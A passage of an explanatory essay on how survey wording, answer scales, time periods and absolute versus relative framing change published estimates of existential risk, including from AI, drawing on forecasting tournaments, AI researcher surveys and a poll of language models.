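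His other suggestion is to quantify a risk only when the number could change a decision. An action that reduces risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the probability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work includes one decision that doesn't depend on the number and one that does. If the lives of all future generations count in full, even their lowest estimate makes preventing extinction at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity, so a government would not need to know which model was right. It would need to know if it discounted future benefits by 5% a year and compared prevention with healthcare. Rich countries typically consider up to $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. The survey estimates put the cost of prevention below that, at $1,300 to $52,000 for each year of life saved, while the pathogen-research model puts it above, at $330,000 to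 $16 million.

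## How question wording and answer scale change the estimate

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. They came largely from Britain and the United States, according to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams. The graduates' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey the institute changed how people gave their answers, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

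### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

People in the first survey answered in percent. In the follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten probabilities for comparison, such as those of a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

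| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X", after ten examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The lower figure, 1 in 15 million, is hard to defend as an estimate. Over 78 years, it amounts to about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. The fossil record of human-like species implies a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, so humanity would have to be about 1,000 times safer than those species were, despite having nuclear weapons.

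AI's share of the estimated risk changed much less than the total did. AI accounted for two-fifths of the total when people answered in percent and half when they answered "1 in X". People may judge how two risks compare more consistently than they judge the size of either one.

The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which change lowered the answers. The scale could have lowered them because people mostly see percentages in contexts such as election forecasts, where the numbers are rarely tiny, and see "1 in X" in lotteries, where the chances are tiny. The examples could also have lowered them, because respondents may have picked a very rare event from the list and decided that extinction was slightly less likely. The median answer is slightly less likely than the example of a newborn becoming president, which fits this explanation.

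Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to four versions of the question: percent or "1 in X", each with and without the examples. If answers in percent also dropped to millionths after people read that lightning kills 0.0003% of people, the examples would be responsible. If "1 in X" produced tiny answers without examples, the scale would be responsible. A fifth version could pair "1 in X" with common events, such as rolling a five on a die, to test whether any list of comparisons lowers the answers or only a list of very rare events.

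### When "1%" means "very unlikely"

Asking for a percentage may also raise estimates because 1% looks like the bottom of the scale. To express 1 in 15 million, a respondent would have to type 0.0000067%. In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 395 Americans to type the percentage chance of human extinction within 50 years. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 34% typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed a number in between.

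A commenter on the survey imagined someone who agrees with experts that an event has a one-in-a-million chance but has forgotten the number. That person types 1% to mean "very unlikely", and may report high confidence because they are sure it is. This could explain why the median confidence in the 50-year estimates was 80 out of 100, even though 49 people volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

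The median is especially sensitive to people typing 1% when they mean a much smaller probability. If everyone who typed 1% had meant one in a million, the true median for 50 years would be one in a million instead of 1%. The mean would fall only from 8% to about 7.8%, because it depends mostly on the people who gave large answers.

Medians can also be unstable when the question stays the same. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people each an identically worded question. One median was 1% and the other was 0.00001% (the 2018 write-up also gives the second figure as 0.0001%). Across his surveys, the means only ranged from 11% to 18%. A median can shift this much when about half the answers are close to zero and half are at 1% or above, because a few answers can determine which group the median falls in.

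Greenberg had people choose from 18 options, six of them below 1%. Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four countries in 2013. Their lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and they labelled 2 in 10 a "Slight possibility". About 24% of their respondents put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% of the Americans who typed in a number in 2018. The labels may have encouraged high answers, but the surveys also differed in country, year and wording.

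Randle and Eckersley asked about humans being "wiped out", whereas Greenberg asked whether they would "go extinct". The 2018 survey used the first phrase with some people and the second with others, and found no significant difference between their answers. But the answers varied so much that, if the groups were about the same size, a real gap of three or four percentage points between their mean estimates for 100 years could easily have looked like chance. The test would have been much less likely to miss an effect as large as the one in the "1 in X" survey.

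### Whether experts and superforecasters are affected

Specialists can find probability scales awkward even in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who had to mark probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They complained that the line gave them very little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. When the researchers asked them to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics instead, they struggled because the disease is rare in the Netherlands, and anyone estimating the chance of human extinction has no cases to picture.

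There are still good reasons to expect a smaller effect in the tournament than among the public. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time, and participants often gave estimates below 1%. Many of the experts also had settled views before they took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* about the 2,778 AI researchers they surveyed in late 2023. Researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher estimates, so Grace and colleagues doubt that a list of rare events would have made them give radically lower ones. This argument is less convincing for the researchers who had thought less about the subject.

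A much smaller effect would still matter. If a change of scale lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000, their median would fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000. A tenfold reduction would lower the experts' median from 6% to 0.6%. Participants also read earlier forecasts, such as 5% for AI, which could have anchored their answers near those values. Repeating the "1 in X" experiment with experts and superforecasters would test how much the scale changes their answers.

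*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) says that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. If so, merely asking about extinction could raise the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true odds. It was also testing new ways to elicit such forecasts. One idea was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. Those comparisons could themselves become anchors, as the examples in the public survey may have done.

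Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, proposed asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. This avoids relying on what people know about lightning, although the ranges offered might still influence them. He also suspected that people write 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about events that improbable. If he is right, errors at the bottom of the scale don't cancel out, and the median of many answers will be too high.

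### Three wordings for AI researchers

Grace and colleagues tested how wording affects experts' estimates. They gave different researchers different versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
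| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers to the question about control are too high to be consistent with the answers to the general one. Any catastrophe caused by people failing to control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means of groups this large. The 2022 edition of the survey had a similar gap, with means of 20.5% and 15.7% and the same two medians, from about 150 people per question. Mentioning loss of control may have given researchers a specific story to imagine, whereas "AI advances" left them to think of one.

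Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be chance. The control wording doubled the median from 5% to 10%, but this exaggerates the change in people's answers. People like round numbers, so the median tends to land on 5% or 10%. On the control wording, 51.4% of researchers answered 10% or more, only just enough to put the median at 10%.

The survey also asked researchers to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist at some point. They gave "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, a mean of 9.0% and a median of 5%. The general question about extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 16.2%. The mean for "extremely bad" should have been higher than that, because the category is wider and the question took the arrival of the technology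 for granted. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered it. The size of this effect is unclear, though, because the means were closer in 2022, at 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general question.

Wording had its largest effects on researchers' estimates of when the technology would exist. Half of them gave the probability that it would exist by certain years. The rest gave the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Both formats describe the same kind of curve, but the 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers an earlier edition of the survey, found differences between these two formats in every prediction question. The survey teams averaged the results in both editions. Averaging avoids choosing a format, but it is accurate only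 if the two formats err by similar amounts in opposite directions.

The gap was even larger between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and people asked about occupations first had to consider specific ones, such as surgeons and truck drivers. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only what was feasible.

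These dates affect risk estimates that, like Carlsmith's, start with the probability that the technology arrives. Someone who relied on the 2047 date would put the chance of arrival by 2070 above 50%, while someone who relied on 2116 would put it below 50%.

### The same question for a Harvard audience and for language models

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports far higher answers to a version of the general question, asked at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, which was based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the AI researchers.

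Kestin and Soares changed the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. That makes the answer close to a business-as-usual estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 60% without intervention and 10% with it, and thinks there is an 80% chance of intervention. With the same beliefs, they would answer 20% to the researchers' question and 60% to Kestin and Soares's.

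The audience also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest, "Under 5%", would cover both the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI and the public's 1 in 30 million. Kestin and Soares counted every answer in that range as 2.5%. In an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers warned that scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman noted that greater precision helped especially with very rare events.

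Offering ranges can influence people's answers as well as make them less precise. "Roughly a coin flip" was the middle of the seven options, and someone with no firm view might have settled there. Rounding alone explains at most 10 points of the 34-point gap between the two means, because the widest ranges covered 20 percentage points and the midpoint of a range is at most 10 points from any exact answer within it.

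Much of the rest probably comes from who attended, since people who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that AI had advanced considerably since the researchers answered in 2023. The talk raised the mean by only about six points, to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 chose a higher range. Some may have been persuaded, while others may have felt social pressure, even though the poll was anonymous.

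Julian Kauk asked 241 language models the general question the researchers had answered, word for word, and reported the results in November 2026 in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

The models' close agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect both the training data, including published expert polls, and developers' choices in aligning the models. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Adding the models to a list of estimates as 241 new opinions would therefore count some of the older ones twice. It is also unclear which figures the models reflect. Ord gave 10% for AI, and the researchers'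 median was 10% for the question about control but 5% for the wording Kauk used.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes) to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but this doesn't show that their estimates are more accurate. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Kauk used a single English prompt, so the study can't show how much a different wording would change the results. The prompt's format also differed from the human survey's. Models had to give a probability between 0 and 1 and a 90% interval, and choose among four causes of catastrophe, each listed with examples.

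### Splitting an outcome into causes or stages

In people, a list of causes can raise an estimate. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains this in terms of how much evidence a description brings to mind. They called the strength of that evidence the description's support, s. When someone compares A with B, the judged probability of A is

P(A) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

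Suppose "human extinction by 2100" has a support of 1 and "no extinction by 2100" has a support of 19. The judged probability of extinction is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Someone then replaces the first description with "extinction from AI, nuclear war, an engineered disease or anything else". Each item brings its own stories to mind, so the total support for extinction might rise to 2. The judged probability would then be 2 ÷ 21, or about 9.5%, although the new description covers the same outcomes.

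The higher answer isn't necessarily worse. A list can remind people of a real danger they had overlooked. It can also make a remote danger seem likely just because it is vivid, which Sandberg and Bostrom warned about in their 2008 survey.

Splitting an outcome can have the opposite effect when people read the probabilities instead of estimating them. Karmarkar and Kupor called this the unlikelihood effect. In one of the 13 experiments by Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024, *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*), one group read that there was a 58% chance of catching an infection from fleas. Another group read about seven kinds of flea, each with a chance of around 8%, for a total of 58%. The second group rated the infection as less likely.

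Karmarkar and Kupor thought that small numbers made the outcome seem unlikely. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that in most of the experiments a small minority of very low answers caused much of the effect, while most people still answered close to the total. In five of the experiments, people who saw the separate chances never saw the total.

Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the flea experiment with 192 participants and asked them to explain their answers. The unlikelihood effect was large among people who didn't mention the 58% and absent among those who did. Some had averaged the seven chances, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. Averaging the 11 rows of Ord's table would likewise give 1.7%, about a tenth of his total. Stating the total beside the rows, as Ord does, should help prevent this mistake.

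Dividing a catastrophe into stages, as Fodor and Carlsmith did, also tends to lower the estimate. The tournament asked about the death of 10% of humanity and about a fall to 5,000 people, but nothing in between. A fall from 8 billion to 5,000 is a loss of 99.99994%. Vasco Grilo, replying to Morris, guessed that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 survivors. He recommended asking about levels in between, and expected much lower estimates of extinction if forecasters worked through separate questions.

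The tournament's medians give a rough idea of how much difference this could make. Superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of extinction. Going from the 7.2 billion survivors of such a disaster to 5,000 takes about six tenfold falls. If extinction always begins with such a disaster, the medians imply an average chance of about 69% for each fall, given the one before. A forecaster who considered each fall separately and gave it 50% would arrive at a 0.14% chance of extinction, a seventh of the superforecasters' median. Even 50% may be too high for a disease, which has more trouble spreading as the survivors become fewer and more isolated, though 69% could be too low for an AI system deliberately hunting down survivors.

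## Risk per year, per century and over all time

Stating a risk per year instead of per century makes it look smaller without changing anyone's belief about it. Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years is the same as about 0.18% a year if the yearly risk stays constant. Unlike the effects of wording and answer scale, this effect follows an exact formula, but only under that assumption.

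### Converting one period into another

The hazard rate, h, is the probability of catastrophe in one year, given that humanity has survived until then. If it never changes, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n, as in the calculation from the survival record, so the total risk over n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n

A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5% per century. The yearly risk equivalent to a given risk per century is 1 minus the hundredth root of the chance of surviving the century. Ord puts that chance at 5/6, which gives 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or 0.18% a year.

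Multiplying the yearly risk by 100 gives nearly the right answer when the risk is small. At 0.1% a year, it gives 10% instead of 9.5%, but at 1% a year it gives 100% instead of 63%. This overstates the risk because a catastrophe can only happen in a late year if humanity has survived all the earlier ones. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate the probability of extinction in a particular year. At a constant 1% a year, that probability is 1% for the first year but only 0.37% for the hundredth, because by then there is a 63% chance that humanity has already died out.

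### The main totals on one scale

The table below converts the main totals to a risk per year and a risk per century, assuming a constant hazard rate. Aird made the same conversion for every row except the two from the 2022 tournament, which took place after his last update.

| Source | Event | Figure as stated | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees | End of our present civilisation | 50% or more by 2100 | 0.71% | 51% |
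| Wells | Extinction | 0.3–0.4% a year | 0.35% | 30% |
| 2008 Oxford survey | Extinction | 19% by 2100 | 0.23% | 20% |
| Simpson | Extinction | 0.2% a year | 0.20% | 18% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 over 100 years | 0.18% | 17% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.079% | 7.6% |
| Leslie | Extinction | 30% or more over 500 years | 0.071% | 6.9% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 1.3% |

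Some apparent disagreements disappear when the estimates are compared over the same period. Over a century, Leslie's estimate is slightly lower than the tournament experts', although his 30% looks five times as high as their 6%. Wells's estimate, however, is about 23 times the superforecasters' over a century, although his 0.35% looks like one of the lowest.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question about the same period, so changing the period leaves the experts' estimate about six times as high. Rees's estimate is still far above everyone else's, partly because he was estimating the end of civilisation, which a change of period can't correct for.

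The size of the remaining gaps depends on the period chosen. Rees's estimate is 55 times the superforecasters' per year and 40 times theirs per century. Over a thousand years, the same two hazard rates would give risks of 99.9% and 12%, a ratio of only eight. Any constant risk approaches certainty eventually, so a long enough period makes every pair of estimates look similar.

### When the risk is uneven

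Someone might expect nearly all of a one-in-six risk over a century to fall within 20 years, while a new technology is spreading and nobody yet knows how to control it. The risk would then be about 0.9% a year in those two decades and close to zero in the other eight, so the average of 0.18% a year would not match the risk in any single year.

Simpson's estimate shows a milder version of the problem. A constant risk of 0.2% a year would add up to more than 15% over the 84 years from 2016 to 2100, but he gives 13% for the rest of the century. In the doomsday argument, the yearly risk falls as the number of past births grows.

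Three people could agree that existential risk over the century is one in six and still disagree about the risk now, because one expects the danger to come early, one expects it to stay constant and one expects it to come late.

| | Early danger | Constant danger | Late danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk, years 1–25 | 0.7% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| Yearly risk, years 26–75 | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
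| Yearly risk, years 76–100 | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.7% |
| **Total for the next 10 years** | **6.8%** | **1.8%** | **0.1%** |
| **Total for the century** | **16.7%** | **16.7%** | **16.7%** |

"Current risk" can mean the risk in the coming year, which is 70 times as high for the person who expects early danger as for the one who expects it late. It can also mean the risk over the coming century as people now judge it, which is the same for all three. Ord's one in six is current only in the second sense, so it doesn't imply that 2027 is especially dangerous.

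The distinction also affects what people should conclude from a quiet period. After 25 years without a catastrophe, the person who expected early danger would put the risk for the remaining 75 years at 0.7%, while the person who expected late danger would still put it at 16.5%.

Forecasts for several dates can reveal which path people have in mind. The 2022 tournament asked for the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. That is far short of an existential catastrophe, but the same method would work for one. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports medians of 0.25%, 1.5% and 4% for superforecasters and 1.22%, 8% and 10.25% for experts. Taking out the risk that belongs to the earlier dates gives the yearly risk in each period:

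| Period | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

For both groups, the yearly risk roughly doubles after 2030. Clancy concludes that both expect something like a "time of perils", meaning a sudden jump in the yearly risk once more people can design dangerous viruses. For the experts, the risk then falls after 2050 to about a seventh of its peak, so their average for the whole period, 0.14% a year, doesn't show the rise and fall they seem to expect.

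This pattern may be weaker evidence about biotechnology than it appears. The experts' median estimates for non-engineered pathogens also imply that annual risk rises from 0.13% to 0.21% and then falls to 0.07%. It is hard to see why the risk from natural pandemics would follow that course. Some experts may have added too little to their 2050 answers when estimating the risk by 2100, which would make the later decades look safer than they believe.

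### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

One of the most quoted yearly figures comes from the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led and the British government published in 2006. The figure was not an estimate. Stern had to weigh the cost of cutting emissions now against benefits to people who would live much later.

Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, gives 3% to 5% a year as the usual range and points out that at 5%, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives five centuries from now. Stern thought it wrong to value people less just because they will be born later. But he accepted that humanity might die out before they are born, and he assumed a 0.1% chance of that each year.

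An extinction risk can serve as a discount rate because a benefit is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. Growiec and Prettner show that for a family line of constant size, with no other reason for impatience, the discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction. At 0.1% a year, a benefit that arrives in a hundred years keeps 90% of its value. At 5% a year, it keeps less than 1%. Stern's small number therefore greatly affected how much weight his model gave to the future, but he had not calculated it from evidence about asteroids, wars or diseases. Aird left it out of the totals in his spreadsheet because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

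Ten years later, other researchers used the figure as an estimate. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. The most detailed account of what followed, *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) by a risk communication consultant, describes a full-page quotation in the report. The quotation called the figure an "estimate" and added that, if the figure was correct, a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

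On 29 April 2016, *The Atlantic* published an article based on that comparison. The version reposted in Naharnet's *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely* left out the condition "if this estimate is correct" and stated as fact that the average American was more than five times likelier to die in an extinction than in a car crash. A few days later, Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, wrote in *Fortune* that the Stern Review "believe" in the 0.1% chance. He compared a 9.5% risk of extinction over a century with a 1 in 120 risk of dying in a car crash over a lifetime, and wrongly converted 1 in 120 to 1.2% instead of 0.8%.

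There were two complaints. Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*, objected to the arithmetic, partly because a lifetime is shorter than a hundred years. Using 80 years instead makes little difference to the comparison. Over that time, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% comes to 7.7%, and an American's yearly 1 in 9,395 chance of dying in a car crash comes to about 0.85%. Extinction would still be about nine times as likely, as it is over a single year.

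The more serious complaint came from a Tumblr post that traced the 0.1% figure to the Stern Review and found that it was an assumption in a model. The Global Priorities Project, where four of the report's five authors worked, accepted the criticism in an errata note and conceded that the report should have been clearer. *The Atlantic* then rewrote its article online and added a note saying that the earlier version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* points out that this note mistakenly gave the figure as a .01 chance, which is ten times too high.

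The correction was therefore about the number's source. Nobody showed that 0.1% was too high or supplied a better figure. In July 2016 IEET, the site of a technology think tank, was still comparing the 0.1% figure with the risk of dying in a car.

Figures that forecasters did intend as estimates can replace it. An American would be equally likely to die from extinction or a car crash if the extinction risk were about 0.011% per year, or 1.1% per century. The superforecasters' median is slightly above that level, and the tournament experts' is about seven times that level. The claim that extinction is the likelier way to die therefore holds on both medians, though only barely on the superforecasters'. The comparison is still between a death rate that statisticians measure every year and a judgement that nobody can check.

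### How people react to accumulated risk

Geier described 0.1% a year as not so bad and 9.5% per century as the bad news. Similarly, Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, thought the yearly figure might not seem worth worrying about but the century figure was. The yearly and century figures are equivalent if the risk is constant, but readers may well find the century figure more worrying, as these writers expected.

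In 1978 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this kind of reaction with seat belts. The chance of dying in a crash on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury about 1 in 100,000. Over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, those risks grow to roughly 1% and 33%. People who read the lifetime figures favoured wearing seat belts more than people who read the single-trip figures. The researchers thought that people treat a risk of one in several million as zero, and so see no reason to protect themselves on each trip.

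These studies measured what people said, which may not predict what they do. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* argues that drivers started wearing seat belts mainly to avoid fines and to set an example for their children, and that risk statistics had little influence.

Later experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond cars, but that a longer period doesn't always sound worse. In 2006 Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated for 30 years than in one stated for a single year. In 2004 Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon found that health risks seemed greater when a message described what happens "every day" rather than "every year", because daily events felt closer. Unlike the seat belt and flood studies, which changed how long a person is exposed, their study changed how often cases seem to occur.

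For existential risk, the two effects could work against each other. A century figure is larger, but much of the century lies beyond the reader's own lifetime. People are also far less likely to ignore a yearly estimate as too small than they are to ignore the risk of a car trip. Ord's 0.18% is about 1 in 550, and even the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 7,800. Ord's risk becomes as small as the seat belt figures only when it is stated for about one day, at 1 in 200,000. Switching from a yearly to a century figure may therefore change people's responses less than the similar switch did for seat belts. An experiment could test this by giving one group 0.18% a year and another one in six per century, and asking both how much governments should spend on prevention.

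A larger risk figure need not make people act, even if it worries them more. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people who come to believe extinction is more likely care less about the future, because they see less chance of having one, and so have less reason to pay for prevention. The effect is small at the yearly rates most researchers give. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% a year lowers the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 5%.

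### One in two for the whole future

Ord also gave an estimate with no end date. Aird quotes him as putting the chance that humanity "avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential" at about one in two. This implies an all-time existential risk of at most about 50%, because the other half also includes the chance that humanity avoids every catastrophe but never achieves much.

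His two figures together imply up to a 40% chance of failure in all the centuries after 2120 combined, compared with 17% for this century. He gives humanity a 5/6 chance of getting through the next hundred years. For the overall chance of success to be 1/2, the chance of success from then on must be 3/5, because 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2.

The two figures are compatible only because Ord expects the dangerous period to be brief. At a constant one in six per century, the chance of survival would fall below half after about 380 years, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 80 million. If the risk were 16.7% this century and fell by a quarter each century (to 12.5%, then 9.4%, and so on), the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be 49.6%. Total risk over an unlimited future can stay well below 100% only if the risk per century falls quickly enough towards zero. The philosopher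 David Thorstad argues that if the risk instead stays high, reducing it this century is worth less than it seems.

Not knowing the hazard rate has a similar effect. At a constant 0.1% a year, the figure Stern assumed, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Someone who instead thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero would still estimate the risk at 0.1% for the coming year. Their estimate for the century would be 9.1%, close to the 9.5% that a constant 0.1% gives. But they would put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at one in two, because humanity survives if the true rate is zero.

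## Absolute and relative reductions in risk

A claim that a treaty would cut existential risk by 10% could mean that it would remove a tenth of the risk (a relative reduction) or 10 percentage points (an absolute reduction). Starting from Ord's estimate of one in six, the relative reduction would leave a risk of 15%, and the absolute reduction would leave 6.7%. The absolute reduction is six times as large, but a writer who leaves out the word "points" can describe both as a 10% cut.

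### One cut in two measures

A relative reduction by a fraction f lowers a risk r to (1 − f) × r, and an absolute reduction by d lowers it to r − d. The two reductions are equal when d = f × r, so converting one measure into the other requires knowing the starting risk.

| Starting risk | After cutting it by a tenth | Points removed | After cutting it by one point | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
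| 1 in 6 | 15% | 1.7 | 15.7% | 6% |
| 6% | 5.4% | 0.6 | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

A policy that removes a tenth of existential risk would lower it by 1.7 percentage points on Ord's estimate of one in six, but by only 0.1 point on the superforecasters' estimate of 1%. A cut of one percentage point would remove about 6% of the risk on Ord's estimate and all of it on the superforecasters'.

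Even people who are trying to keep the two measures apart can mix them up. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023) gave a fall from 20% to 18% as an example of an absolute reduction of 10%, and a commenter pointed out that the reduction was relative. The post also argues that absolute figures overstate a reduction by a factor of 1/r, where r is the starting risk, because they treat every cut as if the starting risk were 100%. "Overstate" seems the wrong word, because calculating how many lives a cut saves on average requires the reduction in percentage points, and a relative figure has to be multiplied by r to get that.

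### Ord's remark on climate change

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that climate change may matter less as a direct threat to humanity's future than as a "risk factor", something that makes other catastrophes more likely. He guessed its size as a risk factor at "between about 0.1% and 1%", but didn't say whether he meant percentage points or a share of the total risk.

| Reading | Fall in total risk without climate change | Total risk left |
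|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.1 to 1 point | 16.6% to 15.7% |
| Share of the total | 0.017 to 0.17 points | 16.65% to 16.5% |

Aird noticed the ambiguity when he entered the remark in his database, and interpreted the range as percentage points. Ord had put the direct risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, and said that it was perhaps a bit bigger as a risk factor. Aird thought this made sense only if the range was in percentage points. That claim is slightly too strong, because the range read as a relative reduction also extends above 0.1 points, though most of it is below.

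Other parts of the interview support Aird's choice. Ord had just guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of existential risk, and had himself converted this to 1 in 60, or roughly a percentage point, so he was already thinking in points. Later he suggested that the strain of climate change might raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth. On his figures, this would add about 1.2 points, which is near the top of the first range and seven times the top of the second.

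Ord also explained why total risk often rises little when one disaster makes another more dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would make natural pandemics ten times as dangerous. Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, so a tenfold increase would add 0.09 percentage points, or 0.0045 after allowing for the 1 in 20 chance. Raising the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by only a tenth would add over 250 times as much.

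Relative cuts can't be added together. If peace between the great powers removes a tenth of the risk and another reform removes a tenth of what remains, the total risk falls from 16.7% to 15% and then to 13.5%, so the reform removes 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.7. Ord warned that risk factors overlap, so eliminating one can reduce the benefit of eliminating the next.

### Where experts and superforecasters disagree most

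The choice of measure can also change a finding. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed most about AI "in percentage point terms". The table below compares the medians of specialists in each field with those of superforecasters.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
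| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Global catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 4 | 2 |

The gap on extinction is more than five times as large for AI as for nuclear war when measured in percentage points, but almost the same when measured as a ratio. Only 13 nuclear specialists took part, and if their median had been 0.6% instead of 0.55%, the ratio would have been larger for nuclear war. For global catastrophe, the gap is larger for AI on both measures.

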